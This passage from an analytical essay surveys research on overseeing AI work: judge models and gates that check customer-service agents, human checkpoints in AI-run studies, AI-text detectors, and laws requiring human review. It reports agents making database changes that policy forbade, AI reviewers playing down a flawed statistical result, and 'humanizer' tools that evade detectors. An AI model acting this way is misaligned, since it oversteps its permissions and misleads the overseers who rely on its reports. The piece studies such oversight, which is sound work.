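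AI reviewers can overlap badly. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated conversations in which AI agents handled requests from airline and shop customers. Sometimes an agent made a database change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking. Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations by hand and confirmed 11 forbidden changes. Several models then judged the same conversations, with and without the policy document.

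| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, no policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1, no policy | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

One of the two weaker models caught one forbidden change and the other caught two, so a company that used both would have caught three at most. Asking the same model twice would have been even less useful, because Im's main judge repeated its verdict in 98.2% of the conversations. The strongest model caught every forbidden change once it had the policy, but only by rejecting most of the correct work too. Eleven cases are too few to estimate rates precisely, and all the judges came from one company.

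The simple rule uses no AI and compares whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. Someone has to specify in advance whether the task calls for a change, and the rule doesn't check what the change contained. It missed 25 conversations in which a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

Still, the rule worked where the judges failed because it used different information. A second check on a legal memo should also use different information, for instance by looking up every cited case in a database, rather than giving the same prose to another reader. Where the facts and rules are explicit, ordinary software may be enough. In Canale's experiment, a plain program that had the facts and rules passed all 1,700 reviews, and no language model did as well.

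### When every gate has to work

Overlapping errors have the opposite effect when a case must pass several different gates, as projects in Canale's benchmark do. If its errors were independent, a model that is right in 95% of single reviews would get all six reviews of a project right about 74% of the time.

The benchmark, published in September 2026, scored 5,094 single reviews by three models. The middle column below shows the result expected if errors were independent, allowing for the mix of five-gate and six-gate projects.

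| Model | Single reviews that passed | Whole projects, if errors were independent | Whole projects that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.0% | 74.7% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 35.6% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 74.2% | 18.6% | 24.7% |

All three models did somewhat better than they would have if their failures had been independent, because the failures clustered in the same projects. For this reason, Canale warns against multiplying single-gate rates. An institution should follow cases from start to finish and count how many had every review done properly.

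It should also look at what counted as failure. Gemini reached the correct decision in every review, and all 85 of its failures were in how it quoted evidence. When Canale accepted quotations that differed only in field order or number format, Gemini's success rate rose to 99.1% for single reviews and 95.0% for whole projects. The other two models each approved one project they should have stopped. So the low whole-project figures come mostly from incomplete or badly formatted records rather than from dangerous approvals, although an auditor may need those records later.

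A single successful run is also weak evidence that a model is reliable. Canale had each model review the same 15 projects three times. Gemini completed nine of the projects correctly every time, Luna did so for three, and DeepSeek for none.

### Human checkpoints in AI research

The best evidence here for adding people comes from social science. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, compared two ways of producing a study with the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one, the model did the whole study unsupervised. In the other, fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication.

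The main comparison used 200 of the 280 runs. Three experts found a critical failure in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the supervised runs. The gap was widest for a little-studied set of population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where 88% of unsupervised runs failed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people help most where the model has seen the least similar material, but four datasets are too few to establish that.

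Of the 100 supervised runs, 16 counted as failures, but in 35 the method couldn't credibly show cause and effect, so at least 19 runs had a serious weakness without counting as failures. This is probably because Zhu and colleagues distinguish a failed output, which goes forward as if it were ready to publish, from a contained failure, which somebody stops or reports honestly. In one run, the model set out to measure how a rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation. A statistical check showed that the groups being compared were already diverging before the scheme began. The AI reviewers played this down in early drafts, but the person at the last gate refused to approve the study.

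Part of the gap between 72% and 16% arises because the unsupervised system had no gate at which anyone could contain a failure. The failure rate for the credibility of the method alone fell from 69% to 35%, which is still a large improvement. Containment is also worth less in some settings than in others. Readers lose little when a bad study stays unpublished, but a tenant still has no advice after a bad memo is stopped.

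The other 80 runs separated the effect of the human gates from that of the fixed code.

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 failed | 7 of 20 failed |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 failed | 14 of 20 failed |

Altogether, 13 of 40 runs failed with human gates and 21 of 40 without. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a plausible range from −1 to 41, so the separate effect of the gates is uncertain. The evidence for fixed code is stronger: 11 of 40 runs failed with it and 23 of 40 without. Zhu and colleagues also designed the system they tested. Their expert judges weren't told which system had produced each study, but a record that ended in a refusal would have revealed it.

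Im's experiment is less encouraging about gates, but it used AI models as gates instead of people. One model checked the evidence before each database change. Further gates sent rejected changes back for correction and, if that failed, ended the conversation. Without gates, the agents made forbidden changes in 60 of 540 conversations (11.1%). Im found no significant improvement with all the gates on.

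The clearest difference favored running without the gates. Among shop conversations handled by GPT-4.1, 17 succeeded only without the gates and four only with them. Alone, this result has a *p*-value of 0.030, but Im made eight comparisons. If eight independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 34% chance of at least one. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.24, and none of the eight results was statistically significant after the correction.

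Judging by the conversation logs, the gates probably misfired because the checking model received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case, the status of a customer's order appeared at character 950, so the gate rejected a legitimate change five times and then ended the conversation. The limit cut off 59.4% of the shop's database replies. Im did not fix the fault and repeat the experiment, so nobody knows how well the gates would have worked with the full conversation.

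The two experiments are compatible because Zhu and colleagues' reviewers had statistical checks and a full record of the work, while Im's gate evaluated changes without some of the facts.

### Why an AI detector can't replace review

Some institutions try to avoid the problem by screening out AI-written text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages by four AI models. The table gives the range of error rates across types of text, from product reviews to novels.

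| Detector | Human text flagged as AI | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% |
| RoBERTa (free, older) | 31–78% | 0.5–51% |

These rates probably overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas set each detector's cutoff using the same passages they tested it on. After a "humanizer" (a tool that rewrites AI text to avoid detection) had processed the AI passages, GPTZero missed around half or more of most types, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Both the writing models and the detectors have changed since 2025. Each passage was also written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, unlike a memo that an associate has partly rewritten.

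Even a perfect AI-text detector would only identify whether an AI wrote the text. Suppose a firm receives 500 AI memos, 8% of them seriously flawed, and 500 human ones, 10% of them seriously flawed. If it rejects every AI memo, it discards 460 sound ones to stop 40 flawed ones. Of the memos it keeps, 10% are seriously flawed, compared with 9% before. A firm whose memos are all AI drafts would learn nothing from the detector.

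A detector can help enforce a disclosure rule by flagging passages that a contractor who declared no AI use should explain. But if detection alone leads to rejection, drafters have a reason to buy a humanizer, which changes the wording but leaves any false citations in place.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow human oversight, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the original start date as 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the requirement, the National Law Review reports. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. A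 tool that marks exams would generally be covered, but a private law firm's drafting tool probably wouldn't.

The Act requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this requirement is hard to enforce, and that the focus on suppliers neglects how a system's design and the setting where people use it cause the bias. For example, a supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how much time a doctor has to review the output. Article 14 therefore mainly requires that effective review be possible. It sets no catch rate and doesn't require seeded tests. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. That is closer to independent checking, but two people looking at the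 same blurred image may well make the same mistake.

Lawyers' duties focus on the individual filing. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis. A court usually asks about the inquiry only after somebody has found an error. In Ayinde v Haringey, decided in June 2025, the English High Court went further. It said that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, that the heads of firms and barristers' chambers must take practical and effective measures to ensure this, and that courts would ask in future cases whether they had. This requires a working system of review, but courts still enforce the requirement after a failure, and a firm can meet it without knowing what share of errors its review catches.

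Canada's best-known disclosure rules are provincial. Newfoundland and Labrador began changing its contract templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after reporters exposed the false citations in its health workforce plan, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. Bidders must now declare every intended use of AI, and the province can refuse, change or audit that use. The Canadian Press found no mention of AI in the 2023 contract for the health plan. Alberta asks companies to keep records of their AI use in case of an audit, while Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no such provisions in March 2026.

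A declaration shows an official where to look, which would have helped the Australian department that didn't know Deloitte had used AI on its citations. But it isn't evidence that anyone checked the citations. The province could get that evidence by using its right to audit to test a sample of claims. Contractors' declarations also miss errors that arise later. When false references turned up in the province's education plan, its authors said the references had probably entered the text inside the government, after they handed over their draft.

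### When required review protects a bad system

Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The requirement then gives false reassurance and legitimises systems that an agency shouldn't use, and the reviewer takes the blame when those systems fail. A researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

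A variation on the first section's example shows how this could happen. In that example, 10% of human drafts were seriously flawed, and 7.1% of memos were still flawed after partners approved them. Suppose that 15% of an AI system's drafts are seriously flawed, and that the firm adopts the system only because partners will review everything. If partners still catch 33% of flawed drafts and stop 2% of sound ones, 10.8% of approved memos are flawed. Clients are then worse off than they were with human drafts, because the firm would not have adopted the system without the promise of review.

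Defenders of mandatory review can reply that the same gate still lowers the risk from 15% to 10.8%. If the firm would have bought the system anyway, clients are better off with the partner's review than without it. Review also gives the client someone to complain to, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that people can stop serious errors when they have the right evidence and the power to refuse. So the dispute depends partly on what the institution would do if the law didn't require review.

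Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The obvious objection is cost, since a useful estimate of the catch rate takes hundreds of planted errors. Small clinics could share a test, though, just as they could share a trial. European airports already follow roughly similar rules when they test baggage screeners with fake bombs.
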